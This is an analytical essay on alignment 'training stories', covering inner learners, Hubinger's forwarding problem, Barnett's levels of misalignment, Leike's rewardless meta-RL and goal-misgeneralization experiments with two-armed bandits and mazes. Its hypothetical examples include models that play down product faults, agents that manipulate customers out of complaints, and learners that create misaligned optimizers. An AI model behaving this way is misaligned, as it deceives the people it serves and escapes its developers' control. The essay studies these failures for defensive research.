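A full specification of a model includes the model's learning almost by definition, but real training stories don't contain full specifications. Suppose a story specifies only that the model "solves new tasks well" from a few examples. Someone gives the model one example, in which 2 becomes 4, and asks what 3 becomes. The answer is 6 if the rule is doubling, 9 if it is squaring, and 5 if it is adding two. A second example, in which 3 becomes 9, would rule out all of these rules except squaring.

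Three models could each favour a different one of these rules and still agree once they have seen enough examples. If the developers always test with plenty of examples, all three get the same score and fit the specification. An inner learner therefore has its own inductive bias, and the specification does not determine it, just as training data can fail to determine what the whole model learns.

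The same examples can also fit more than one aim. Suppose a user shows a model her past replies to customers and asks it to answer a new message. One model learns to write what she would have written, and another learns to write whatever will keep the customer happy. Her past replies were both honest and well received, so they fit either aim, and both models do well on the earlier tasks. But when a customer asks about a fault in the product, the first model admits the fault and the second plays it down.

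The developers could close the gap by adding a sentence to the specification that tells the model to work out what the user would have written, and write that. But that sentence states what the inner learner should aim at, which is what the every-level view requires. The two views then differ only about whether the sentence belongs in the description of the model or under its own heading.

A defender of the final-model view could try to specify the model fully without mentioning aims, for example by listing all the network's weights. But the training story also has to include an argument that such a model is desirable, and a list of weights doesn't help with that until someone has worked out what the model does with the data it receives. For the model that answers customers, that means finding out whether it is trying to write as the user would or to please the customer. The desirability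 argument therefore has to include the aim, even though the specification left it out.

The developers could also limit the inner learner without choosing its aim. In a training story for Microscope AI, another of the eleven proposals, people would train a purely predictive model and use transparency tools to learn from its knowledge, instead of letting it act. According to the reader's notes, the training goal is a model that predicts using concepts people can understand and performs no internal optimization. The last condition excludes a whole class of inner learners without giving any of them an intended goal. For the customer replies, the developers could specify that the model may pick up tone and format from the examples but must not change what it tells customers about the product. Many different learners fit that description, and they are much less likely to mislead anyone. On this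 permitted-class view, developers don't have to choose between a vague specification and a goal for every learner.

### How much detail is enough?

Hubinger argues that a training goal should describe the model in enough mechanistic detail to reflect how it will generalize. Beyond that, he usually wants as much detail as possible, though he accepts that developers will rarely know enough to program the algorithm by hand. He would also like sensitivity analyses, which estimate how far training would miss its goal if part of the rationale were slightly wrong.

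For a model that learns from its prompt, that learning is a large part of how it generalizes. To predict what GPT-3 will do with a kind of task that was not in its training data, researchers need to know what it does with the examples in its prompt. The description "solves new tasks well" specifies how good the results should be but not how the model gets them. By Hubinger's standard it is underspecified, for the same reason as the proposal to reward agents for cooperating. So even on its proponents' own terms, the final-model view requires a training story to examine the model's learning as well as describe its general abilities.

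The standard doesn't require equal detail for every inner learner. A story can usually describe linear attention as a memory for the text so far, because the exact rule for storing words rarely determines whether the model behaves well. A story about the model that answers customers needs more detail, because what that model infers from the user's old replies determines whether it is honest with new customers. A sensitivity analysis could help separate these cases by estimating how much a small change to the inner learner would change the model's behavior.

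### What the model takes from its input

The premise that behaviour depends on the algorithm is incomplete, because behaviour also depends on the input. Let θ be the model's weights and x its input, so that its output is f(θ, x). After training, θ is fixed, and the training story describes the algorithm f(θ, ·). But x may contain worked examples, a long manual or a week of correspondence, and the model may behave very differently depending on which it is given.

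A trained model can be compared to an interpreter, the program that runs code written in a language such as Python. An interpreter's specification can be exact and complete, and together with a program's text it determines the result of running that program. But nobody can tell from the specification alone whether the next program will sort a list or delete a company's files.

GPT-3 is less predictable than an interpreter, but its behavior also depends on its input. In a related discussion, one participant argued that GPT-3 mostly behaves well on typical inputs either because it isn't optimizing anything or because it is optimizing for something people want. On this account, if GPT-3 is malign, it is because some inputs unlike those in training would lead it to optimize for something else. The participant thought that adversarial training, in which developers look for such inputs and train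 the model on them, could in principle help. If this account is right, GPT-3 may have different aims on different inputs and no aim on many of them, so a specification may not be able to state a single aim for it.

*Levels of goals and alignment* separates cases in which people specify an AI's goal directly from cases in which the AI infers its goal, as it does in reinforcement learning. Its example is an artificial mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The mouse inferred its goal, whatever it was, during training, so a description of the finished mouse could include it. A language model that works out its task from a prompt makes this kind of inference again each time someone uses it, after the developers have finished describing it.

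A defender of the final-model view can reply that a model is not desirable if some inputs would lead it to do harm, so the story fails its own test without anyone having to state goals for inner learners. This is correct, and it saves the premise, but it makes desirability a much larger claim. The developers now have to show that every model that fits the specification behaves acceptably on every input it could receive.

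Nobody can check that claim by testing every input, so the developers would have to argue from what the model can and cannot learn from its input. For instance, they might claim that a prompt can teach the model facts, formats and the user's preferences but cannot change whose instructions it follows. This claim is about the inner learner, and a training story that describes only the model's general abilities does not support it.

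Even a complete account of f(θ, ·) leaves out any separate network that the model trains. If the model keeps learning after its release, θ also changes, so the final model described in the training story is only a starting point.

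## Can a learner with the right goal produce learners with the wrong one?

Hubinger argued in 2019 that a model with exactly the goal its developers intended could still train a separate network that ends up with a different goal. This could happen even though the model has good reason to want the network to share its goal.

### The forwarding problem

The argument appears in a short passage of Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), a post he wrote at OpenAI with guidance from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In it, Hubinger looks for a way to guarantee that a model never behaves "unacceptably". This is a weaker demand than good performance, because honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting both count as acceptable. He then lists cases that would be hard for any such guarantee to cover, including a model that does its own learning.

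Until then he had mostly assumed that the danger in such a model came from its objective, and that aligning the objective would be enough. But a model can have an aligned objective and an unaligned search process. Developers who have a guarantee about their own training process still have to "forward" that guarantee to the learning process that the model runs.

His example is a model that has learned to do its own expected risk minimization. Expected risk is a policy's average loss over all the cases it will meet. A learner cannot see those cases, so in practice it takes a set H of candidate policies and n examples, and picks the candidate with the lowest average loss on the examples:

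ĥ = the h in H that minimizes (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures the error. Hubinger points out that even a strong guarantee that the model isn't deceiving anyone may not extend to ĥ.

He doesn't give a worked example, but one is easy to construct. A model at a heating company has the goal of getting urgent messages to an engineer first. It takes 1,000 old messages, labels them correctly and trains a small classifier on them. The urgent messages happen to be exactly the ones from hospitals, so a classifier that flags descriptions of dangerous faults and one that flags hospitals both have zero loss. The hospital rule is simpler, so the search picks it. When a school reports a gas leak, the classifier doesn't flag the message, and it waits until Monday. The model's goal and ℓ were both right, but the inductive bias of the model's search chose between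 the two classifiers, and the goal had no effect on that choice.

The problem in the maze with red doors recurs here, one level down. Developers who know about it can vary their training data or examine the resulting network, but the model would have to take the same care with its classifier.

A missed message might still count as an honest mistake by Hubinger's standard. The problem is more serious if the model trains an agent that talks to customers. Suppose the customers in the company's records whose faults were fixed were also the ones who said they were satisfied. An agent trained on those records could learn to get people to say they are satisfied, and it would do this by talking them out of their complaints.

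Some kinds of guarantee about a model clearly do not carry over to the agents it trains. In the simplest case Hubinger considers, each use of a model has the same unknown chance of being acceptable, and before any evidence every value of that chance is equally likely. After n acceptable uses, the probability of at least one unacceptable use in the next m is m/(n + m + 1). For a model with a million acceptable uses and 10,000 to come, that is just under 1%. But the count starts again with each new system, so the million uses are not evidence about an agent that the model trained yesterday. If the model has tried that agent out 1,000 times without trouble, the formula gives 91% for the agent's next 10,000 uses. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, so neither figure is a forecast.

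Hubinger mentions two other ways the guarantee can fail. One is his theoretical counterexample about minimal circuits, the smallest circuits that can do a given task. The other is a deceptive model that deliberately chooses a search likely to produce policies aligned with itself. That model's goal was wrong from the start, so this case doesn't show what a learner with the right goal would produce.

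### One stream of data, many small tasks

Hubinger supports his wider concern by accurately quoting a DeepMind report, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). In it, Ortega, Wang and colleagues warn that meta-learning can happen spontaneously when an agent of limited capacity learns online from a single source of data, and that "we cannot easily control *what* will be meta-learned". They add that the result could have undesirable properties, and that AI safety researchers regard this as an open problem.

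A simple case of planned meta-learning helps show how this can happen. Suppose developers have two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. They repeatedly pick a coin at random, toss it several times and train a network to predict each toss. If the first toss is heads, there is a 90% chance that the coin is the heads-heavy one, so the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A well-trained network will give that answer, although nobody programmed it to reason about coins, because 82% of sequences that begin with heads have heads on the second toss. The network learns from the tosses which coin it is probably seeing, even though its weights are fixed.

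Ortega and colleagues show that the limits of an agent's memory divide data from a single source into tasks, even though nobody picks the tasks. The source has a hidden state, which changes by a fixed rule and produces the observations. The agent updates its memory from each observation. If the memory has finitely many possible states and the stream never ends, the agent must return to at least one state, m\*, again and again. It can't tell one visit to m\* from another, so each visit is like the start of a new episode. What happens next depends on the source's hidden state at the time of the visit, which corresponds to the unknown coin.

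In their tabulated example, the agent is in m\* at steps 2, 4, 7 and 10. The stream therefore splits into pieces of two, three and three observations, and the "task" in each piece is the state the source was in at step 2, 4 or 7. Training the agent on a long enough window of the stream in effect trains it on a batch of small tasks.

A program trained to predict tomorrow's weather from one long record could develop an inner learner, even if its developers only wanted a forecast. Suppose its memory returns to the same state after every run of dull days. The weather that follows depends on the season, which the program hasn't stored, so to predict well it has to learn how to infer the season from the next few days.

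The proof guarantees only an eventual return to m\*, and a memory of just 100 bits has about 10³⁰ states, so in practice networks would have to rely on similar states, not identical ones. Ortega and his co-authors note that the argument extends beyond finite sets but leave out the mathematics. The argument makes unplanned adaptation look normal, but it doesn't show that the resulting learner would have a search or a goal, so it is little help in explaining unplanned goals.

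It is also about the step from the developers' training to the model, while forwarding is about the step from the model to whatever the model trains. But the same conditions can hold at the later step. For example, an AI agent that keeps training a small network on its own activity log has one source of data and a network of limited capacity. Even if the agent chose the network's objective carefully, the network may adapt in ways the agent did not choose.

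### Three goals in one maze

In *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* (2022), Peter Barnett discusses the forwarding problem and numbers the levels at which alignment can fail. Level 0 is outer alignment and level 1 is inner alignment. If the mesa-optimizer creates its own optimizer, level 2 is the match between their objectives, and so on. For example, if humans are evolution's mesa-optimizers, a person who wants status but builds an AI to maximize a factory's paperclip output has caused a failure at level 2. If the AI learns some other aim, that is a failure at level 3.

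His clearest example is a square maze that runs from the origin, (0, 0), to the exit at (10, 10). Developers train an agent to reach the exit, but because the exit never moves, the agent instead learns to get as close as it can to (10, 10). While it is running, the agent devises a routine for finding its way that maximizes its distance from the origin. All three objectives lead to the same square in this maze, because no other square is further from the origin than the exit.

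Now let the maze run to (20, 20) and put the exit at (20, 0).

| Square | Distance to the exit | Distance to (10, 10) | Distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0) | 0 | 14.1 | 20 |
| (10, 10) | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| (20, 20) | 20 | 14.1 | 28.3 |

The best square is (20, 0) under the developers' objective, (10, 10) under the agent's and (20, 20) under the routine's. If the routine controls where the agent goes, the agent ends up at a square that is wrong by its own objective as well as the developers'.

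Tests may not reveal that the routine and the agent have different objectives. If the developers keep the small maze and move the exit to (0, 10), they will see the agent go to the wrong corner but will not detect the difference, because both objectives still favour (10, 10). If they use the large maze with the exit at (20, 20), the routine takes the agent to the exit and the system passes, because the two errors cancel.

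Barnett compares the levels to the game of telephone, in which a message gets more garbled with each person who passes it on. If each step preserved a goal with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the goal would survive ten steps about 60% of the time. The large maze shows that a particular chain can also return to the right answer, though not reliably.

In Barnett's version, the agent's goal is already wrong before it devises the routine, so he observes that it hardly matters to the developers which of the two wrong objectives the agent ends up pursuing. To test whether a learner with the right goal can go astray, we can change the example so that the agent does aim for the exit, and the exit is always in the corner furthest from the origin during training. The agent could still devise the routine that moves away from the origin, since it works every time in training. When the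 exit is at (20, 0), the routine takes the agent to the wrong place even though its goal is right.

In another of his examples, a language model learns to classify scientific papers, and part of it becomes an optimizer that writes summaries. This summarizer creates another model to describe equations in words, and trains it on the summarizer's ratings of its descriptions. The equation model might then produce whatever the summarizer finds most believable, whether or not it is true. Or it might have an unrelated aim, such as writing the longest possible text, and give good descriptions until the summarizer depends on it.

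Barnett counts both as failures at level 2, but their causes differ. In the case of the believable descriptions, the summarizer chose a bad criterion, and the equation model met it. In the other case, the equation model did well on the criterion while aiming at something else. Gradient descent has no aim beyond its loss function, so it can only produce the second kind of failure. A creator with aims of its own can also specify them badly, as human developers do. Outer and inner alignment therefore both come up again each time one learner deliberately makes another.

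### Would a competent optimizer create a rival?

An agent that reaches (20, 20) and finds no exit there would presumably stop using its routine. Barnett himself raises a general version of this objection, which is that a competent optimizer has strong reasons not to create another powerful optimizer with different goals. Gradient descent can produce one by accident because it does not plan ahead, but a good planner would create one only after concluding that it would help.

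Barnett replies that competence comes in degrees. An optimizer with low competence cannot create another one, so there is nothing to align. One with high competence can create others and make sure they share its objective. In between, there may be a range where an optimizer can create another but can't align it, or fails to see that creating it is a bad idea. A model could start below this range and enter it as training goes on. Barnett compares such a model to people who can invent a dangerous technology before they are wise enough to control it.

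The reply depends on whether the ability to build a learner arrives before the ability to align it. If aligning a learner takes no more competence than building one, there is no dangerous range in which a builder can do the second but not the first. There is decent evidence that aligning takes more, at least for people, who are in the dangerous range today. Training a small network takes a few lines of code, whereas finding out what goal a large one has learned is an open research problem.

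Humans also know that they are in the middling range. This weakens Barnett's argument, because recognizing that one can't yet align a new optimizer takes far less skill than aligning it. A model with the right goal and modest self-knowledge could refrain from building one, or ask the developers first. The range is dangerous only if the model overrates its control or accepts the risk because the new optimizer is so useful.

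The upper end of the range is also less safe than it looks. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a problem called robust delegation, in which an agent wants to create a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. The first agent has all the power in the sense that it decides what the successor will be like, but the successor has all the power in the sense that it is much more intelligent. So the threshold a rises with the ability of whatever the agent is building, and an optimizer that can easily align weak helpers may again be unable to align a strong one.

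MIRI, an AI safety research institute, gives the related advice that an agent with intelligent parts should not rely on being able to outsmart them. It cites generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other and training can fail if one becomes too strong. In Barnett's story, the summarizer's judgement is the only check on the equation model, so the check works only while the summarizer is hard to fool.

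How likely this is depends a good deal on where the new learner would run. Barnett thinks it incredibly unlikely that a model would build a second optimizer out of its own weights, or run one on a simulated computer inside itself. He expects the problem to arise, if it does, when people give a model lasting resources, such as the ability to write and run programs. Developers now routinely give language models that ability, but it is uncertain whether the networks a model trains would be optimizers. Gradient descent may favour search because a search routine is compact. A model's own training methods need not favour it, though Barnett would not be surprised if they did.

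### "Hereditary" solutions, and a change of mind

Barnett concluded in 2022 that developers should avoid learned optimization altogether. The alternatives he considered were to align a mesa-optimizer and stop it from creating more optimizers, or to allow any number of levels of optimizers as long as each was robustly aligned with the one above. Both seemed very difficult to him because they depend on predicting what an optimizer of middling competence will do.

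Several commenters did not think avoidance was a real option. One concluded that the best way to prevent alignment failures in artificial general intelligence would be not to create it. Others argued that models that optimize will be more powerful and useful than models that don't, so developers will build them, and that general intelligence needs planning in any case.

One commenter suggested that solutions to inner alignment should be "hereditary". A model would have a technique for creating new optimizers that aligns them with the base objective and also teaches them the technique. If each learner aligned the next one only with itself, small errors could add up. Aligning every learner directly with the base objective would avoid this, but the technique and the understanding of the base objective must still be passed on accurately.

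Barnett thought this route was possible but that nobody understood optimizers well enough to take it. He also worried that a model with exactly the right objective might have a faulty optimization process and create a misaligned optimizer by mistake, most likely partway through training. The commenter agreed hereditary alignment was hard, but saw no reason to think avoiding all mesa-optimization would be much easier.

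In 2023 Barnett added a note at the top calling the post "pretty confused and confusing". He singled out only the proposed remedy, avoiding mesa-optimizers, which no longer seemed to him even a coherent aim and sounded like never building powerful AI. He thought the post came close to important problems, such as robust delegation, but offered little that was useful. He did not go through it claim by claim, so it isn't clear how much of the argument for level 2 failures he would still defend.

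He was right to give up the remedy. A rule against optimizers would forbid a model from fitting a straight line to a company's sales figures, because that means searching for the slope and intercept with the smallest squared error. The line-fitting procedure's objective also differs from the model's own, which makes it a mismatch at level 2 in the numbered scheme. But nobody should worry about this mismatch, because a fitted line cannot plan and does nothing unless someone uses it.

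### A missing rationale, not a missing goal

A level 2 failure is possible because more than one result can fit a criterion and a limited set of examples, which is as true of a model's training runs as of the developers'. This possibility does not depend on Barnett's remedy. Anyone who accepts that gradient descent can produce a network with the wrong aim has to accept that a model training another learner can too, unless there is a reason to expect the model to be more careful.

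Mistakes like the heating company's classifier should be common, since people often make them when training classifiers. For a well-aligned model to create a capable agent with a different aim, it would also have to be able to run substantial training, misjudge its control over the resulting agent and give that agent the means to act. Neither Hubinger nor Barnett reports a case of this or estimates its probability.

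The forwarding problem counts against a story that describes only the model's own goal, but it doesn't show that the story must state a goal for every learner the model might create. At the heating company, the model knew that the classifier should flag urgent messages, so writing this goal into the training story would have changed nothing. The story lacked a rationale, meaning a reason to expect the model's search to produce a classifier with that goal. Developers also couldn't list every goal in advance for an agent that trains dozens of small networks a week for purposes they can't foresee.

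Limits on the search and its results are easier to write in advance. The developers could require that the model train only classifiers, that it test each one on cases a person chose, and that no classifier send messages or start programs. These rules might not have caught the hospital classifier unless somebody had included a school among the test cases, but they would have prevented the more dangerous result, an agent that talks customers out of their complaints. To this extent, the argument supports the permitted-class view.

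The every-level view has more support when the model's job is to create something as capable as itself, as in robust delegation. A rule that allows only harmless kinds of learner would then forbid what the developers want. If they permit such a successor, limits on its type don't settle whether it will use its abilities well, so the training story has to include a claim about what the successor aims at and a reason to believe that the model can give it that aim.

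## What would a story that covers every level say?

Checking a claim about what a successor aims at requires an aim definite enough to compare with the one the developers wanted. Jan Leike's *What is inner alignment?* describes a setting in which a learner's aim is that definite.

### Learning a task without seeing the reward

Leike, an AI safety researcher, considers a variant of RL² that he calls "rewardless meta-RL". In RL², a network adapts to each new task from its observations and rewards. In Leike's variant, the network sees only observations while it works on a task. When the task ends, the training process adds up the rewards the network earned and uses the total to adjust the weights. After training, no rewards are computed.

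The network can get a high total reward only by inferring from its observations which outcomes are rewarded. So Leike expects it to learn a representation of the reward function, usually one that people can't easily find or read in the weights.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives a plausible example of this setup. A company that makes robot chefs fits a few laboratory kitchens with expensive sensors that detect scratched counters, water damage and broken furniture. It trains the robot there, using the sensor readings as the reward. Customers' kitchens have no such sensors, so the robot has to learn its way around each new kitchen without any signal that it has scratched the counter. Beck and colleagues point out that a learner without rewards may still learn to maximize them by maximizing things that correlate with them. The method works because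 of this, but it can also go wrong for the same reason.

Researchers already build systems of this kind. No-Reward Meta Learning updates the agent using a learned estimate of how good each action was in place of the missing reward. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives faulty sensors as one reason rewards may be missing, and studies agents that must adapt to force fields pushing them in different directions.

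According to Beck and colleagues, the tasks in this line of research share one definition of success and differ only in how the world responds to the agent. Leike also wants to cover language models, where each prompt can set a new goal. He describes a model that developers train by reinforcement learning to follow prompts containing a few worked examples. It may misread the goal of a new prompt and then plan carefully towards the wrong one. This case can fit the setup if we treat the prompt as part of what the model observes. The fixed reward function then becomes something like "whatever the writer of this prompt wanted", which is much harder to learn than scratches on a counter.

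### Leike's definition

Leike defines a network as inner misaligned if the reward function it implicitly represents doesn't match the desired reward function on the tasks it encounters after training. He illustrates this with maze experiments by Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in which the agent was rewarded during training for reaching a gem that was always yellow. When later given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, the agent consistently went for the star. Leike concedes that training gave the agent no way to determine which way to generalize.

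Hubinger's definition compares the learned objective with the base objective instead. If the sensors in the laboratory kitchens miss scorch marks, and the robot learns to care about exactly what the sensors measure, then by Hubinger's definition the robot is inner aligned and the fault lies in the reward. By Leike's definition it is inner misaligned, because the company wanted unscorched counters. Leike's definition suits a training story better, since a training goal describes what the developers want and not only what they managed to measure.

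Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, calls Leike's formulation a useful lens but finds it simpler to talk about goals directly. He counts something as a policy's goal if the policy represents it internally and the representation strongly correlates with how highly the policy values an outcome. Under that definition, a policy without goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. Leike's setup has the practical advantage that small cases can be worked out completely.

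### Two arms, two signals

Leike's toy example uses bandits, which are slot machines with several arms. Pulling an arm shows the network a list of numbers o but never the reward, which is r = f(o) for some fixed function f. The network has to approximate f. If the arms later show unfamiliar numbers, its approximation may be poor, and it will then choose arms using the wrong reward function.

The smallest version that shows the problem has two arms and two signals, with figures invented here for illustration. Each arm shows a pair (s1, s2), and the true reward is s1. In 99% of the training tasks, one arm shows (1, 1) and the other (0, 0). In the remaining 1%, one shows (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), so the two signals favour different arms. The network tries both arms and then chooses one, and only the final choice counts.

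One network might learn to rank the arms by s1. It always finds the rewarded arm, so it averages 1.00. Another might learn to rank them by s2. It finds the rewarded arm in 99% of tasks and gets nothing in the other 1%, where s1 and s2 conflict, so it averages 0.99. If s1 and s2 conflict in half of the tasks after training, the first network still averages 1.00, but the second drops to 0.50.

By Leike's definition, the s2 learner was inner misaligned all along, even in the weeks when its results looked excellent. To match, the two functions only have to rank the options in the same order. A network that scores each arm as s1 + 0.1 × s2 has the wrong formula, but it always chooses correctly because it gives the arm showing (1, 0) a score of 1 and the arm showing (0, 1) a score of 0.1.

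*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this form. It involves a true goal and a proxy goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. In some tasks pursuing the proxy loses no reward, and in others it can. The second kind makes up a share α of training tasks and a larger share β of later ones. Training in practice stops near the best score, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that scores within ε of the best in training pursues the proxy perfectly afterwards, and falls short of the best possible result by at least β times the reward lost per task. In the two-armed case α is 0.01, β is 0.5 and the loss is 1, which gives the shortfall of 0.50. The theorem shows that such a policy exists but does not settle whether training would find it, because it does not model inductive bias.

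### One system, three stories

Developers of the two-armed system could write its training story under any of the three views. The permitted-class story also needs a known safe option that always gives a reward of 0.4.

| | Final-model story | Every-level story | Permitted-class story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | After trying both arms, the network picks the better one on nearly every task. | The network estimates each arm's reward from s1 alone and picks the higher. Any learner it produces does the same, and so does any learner that one produces. | If s1 and s2 favour the same arm, the network picks it. If they conflict, the system takes the safe option. |
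| Desirability | A network that nearly always picks the better arm earns nearly the maximum. | The reward is s1, so this learner picks the better arm however often the signals conflict. | No learner in this class can act on a misleading signal, and none ever earns less than 0.4. |
| Constraints | The network averages at least 0.98 in training. | The network averages 1.00 in training, which a learner that ranks by s1 can reach. | A check outside the network blocks both arms whenever the signals conflict. |
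| Nudges | Training rewards good choices. | Developers make half the training tasks conflicting, so ranking by s2 costs 0.50 per task instead of 0.01. | Nothing has to favour s1 over s2, because both rankings lead to the same choices under the check. |

The final-model story is easy to write but of little use here. The s2 learner satisfies it, since 0.99 is above 0.98. A stricter author could demand the better arm on every task the network might meet. That would exclude the s2 learner on paper, in line with the argument that a full specification already covers inner learners. But the rationale would still have to explain why training produces such a network, when training rewards the two learners almost equally. Testing might not tell the two apart either. A random test of 100 tasks from the training mixture has a 37% chance of containing no conflicting task (0.99 to the power of 100), and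 the two networks behave identically on all other tasks.

The every-level story rules out the s2 learner in two ways, by naming s1 in the specification and by penalizing the mistake in training. It is also the only one of the three stories under which the system keeps scoring 1.00. But it requires the developers to know that they want s1, to have some way to find conflicting tasks, and to have the true reward on those tasks so they can train on more of them.

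It may be possible to meet this last requirement without knowing about s2 in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues train agents against an adversary that chooses tasks by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a task and the score the agent got. The s2 learner's regret is 1 on a conflicting two-armed task and 0 on every other task, so the adversary would give it conflicting tasks until it stopped using s2. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible is equally close to the best possible score on any mixture of the available tasks.

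The experimental results are messier than the theorem. In one experiment, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of mazes, the mouse learned to go to the corner and ignore the cheese unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another environment, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, having it elsewhere in 1% of cases was enough. Training against the adversary worked in the corner maze at 1%. But in a game with keys and chests, one version of the method did worse than ordinary training, because the adversary had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results and its estimates were poor. Because these agents had no memory, none of them was learning within a task, so the experiments are good evidence about which goal training gives a network but only suggestive about the goals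 of learners inside one.

Unlike the other two stories, the permitted-class story doesn't remove the s2 learner. The network may rank by s2 forever, but under the check it makes exactly the same choices as a network that ranks by s1, so the story can leave the network's goal unspecified.

| What the system does after exploring | Average in training | Average later |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks by s1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
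| Ranks by s2 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Takes the safe option when the signals conflict | 0.994 | 0.70 |

With the safe option, the training average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.994, and the later average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. That later average is 0.30 below that of a network with the right goal and 0.20 above that of a network with the wrong one. Whether the safe option is better depends on how likely the developers think the right goal is. If p is the probability that training produced the s1 learner, letting the network choose on conflicting tasks scores p on average, so the safe option is better only if p is below 0.4. If the developers think the two learners are equally likely, letting the network choose is better. But if a wrong choice does real damage, so that the wrong arm loses 9 points instead of scoring 0, the safe option is better whenever p is below 0.94.

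Training would also gradually remove the caution if the network had to learn it, because always following s1 scores 1.00 and caution scores 0.994. The developers can avoid this by putting the check in ordinary code outside the network, as in the table, or by changing the training reward so that guessing on a conflicting task scores lower than the safe option.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut makes the general case for such limits. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on an empty counter and then finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three fit everything the robot saw in training. Plaut concludes that even clever generalization cannot settle such cases, so agents should recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask for help, or fall back on something safe until help comes.

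Recognising the situation is the hard part. In the two-armed system the check is a single comparison, but only because somebody wrote down both signals. Plaut and his collaborators tested recognition without that advantage in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right during training. Their agent learned to run to the right, and when they moved the coin it jumped over it and kept going. They let the agent hand control to an expert and compared methods for deciding when it should. Sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were crude: the agent asked either when its top choice of action had a low probability, or with a fixed chance at every step. Plaut notes that the fixed chance worked because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun, so help could arrive late.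 A permitted-class story that relies on the learner's own sense of unfamiliarity therefore has little support at present, and one that relies on an outside check is only as good as the list of signals to compare.

### Counting the claims

A story that covers every level is short for two arms because there is only one goal to state. Each additional learner adds claims that could be false. Five learners with two claims each, one about the goal and one about the reason to expect it, make ten claims. If each claim holds with probability 95%, independently of the others, all ten hold only about 60% of the time. To be 95% sure of the whole story, the developers would need to be about 99.5% sure of each claim, and few claims about what a neural network has learned justify that much confidence.

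An inductive clause in the every-level specification makes the list unnecessary. The clause is that every learner that ranks by s1 produces only learners that rank by s1. If this holds and the network ranks by s1, then by induction every later learner does too. The clause is also the written form of the proposal that solutions to inner alignment should be hereditary.

But a single exception breaks a proof by induction. If the clause fails 1% of the time per generation, it holds through 100 generations with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it is more likely than not to have failed after 69. If developers check between generations and catch and repair nine failures out of ten, the rate falls to 0.1% and the clause holds through 100 generations about 90% of the time. This compounding matters little for a system that trains a single round of classifiers, because it has only one generation.

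Both calculations depend on how the failures relate to each other, and independence is often a bad assumption. The ten claims may all rest on the same belief, for instance that s1 is the reward. If that belief is false, all ten fail, and if nothing else can go wrong, the whole story holds with probability 95%, not 60%. If instead no two claims can fail together, the chance that all ten hold is only 50%. Without knowing how the claims depend on each other, the developers can say only that the probability is between 50% and 95%.

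For the inductive clause, the multiplication is exact if 1% is the chance of failure at each generation given that the clause has held so far. But this chance may not stay the same. Suppose half of all clauses that developers might write never fail, while the other half fail 2% of the time per generation. The chance of failure at the first generation is still 1%, but the chance of getting through 100 generations is 57%, because a clause that has lasted a while is probably one of those that never fail. The chance of failure can also rise. If each learner is more capable than the one that made it, the inductive step gets harder every time, and a good record over the first ten generations is weak evidence about the fiftieth.

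Shared causes also weaken the permitted-class story. If one outside check restrains every learner in the system, the story needs few claims, but a fault in that check leaves all the learners unrestrained at once.

### Does inner alignment reduce to outer alignment?

Leike offers a way to avoid much of this work. He argues that developers can reduce inner alignment problems to problems they already have to solve for outer alignment. If they have a reward function they trust on the new tasks, they can retrain the network on those tasks. This would work well in the two-armed system. Once half the tasks are conflicting, ranking by s1 earns 0.50 more per task than ranking by s2, which is fifty times the difference in the original training.

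The claim depends on three requirements. Developers need a reliable way to evaluate what the network does on the new tasks, to provide a training signal. They need to detect that the tasks have changed. Where mistakes are serious, they also need safe exploration, meaning that the network stays out of dangerous situations until they have retrained it.

Using a trusted reward is in tension with the setup, which began by removing the reward. If the company could put sensors in every customer's kitchen, the robot would not need its own estimate of the reward. The reduction therefore applies where rewards are expensive but obtainable. The company could install sensors in just a few customers' homes, because if half of the tasks are conflicting, five random checks would all miss the problem only 3% of the time. A trusted reward is harder to get when nobody can judge the result. A person rating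 a model's draft replies to customers may prefer a reassuring reply to an honest one, and retraining on those ratings would reinforce the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume a reliable reward on the rare tasks that matter, but they say that in practice the reward may be wrong in exactly those cases.

In the two-armed system, the change is easy to detect by counting conflicts, because their rate rises from 1% in training to 50% later. It is harder to detect by examining tasks one at a time, because every conflicting task that appears later also appeared in training, just less often. Standard detectors also struggled in CoinRun, where only the position of a small object changed.

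Leike adds that the network can cause the change itself. For example, a language model that has learned to play new board games from a description of the rules might be rude to the people it plays with. Some of them leave, and those who stay tend to invent a different sort of game, with winning conditions that the model misreads. Retraining then has to keep up with a shift that the model is causing. If the reward comes from a model of human judgement, developers also have to update that model quickly, or the network will learn to exploit its errors.

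The need for safe exploration depends on how much harm a mistake can do. The two-armed learner finds out what an arm shows by pulling it, which harms nobody, but a robot chef that explores by heating whatever it finds in the cupboards could start a fire. Beck and colleagues point out that an agent learns to take more risks while exploring if training doesn't count that period towards its score.

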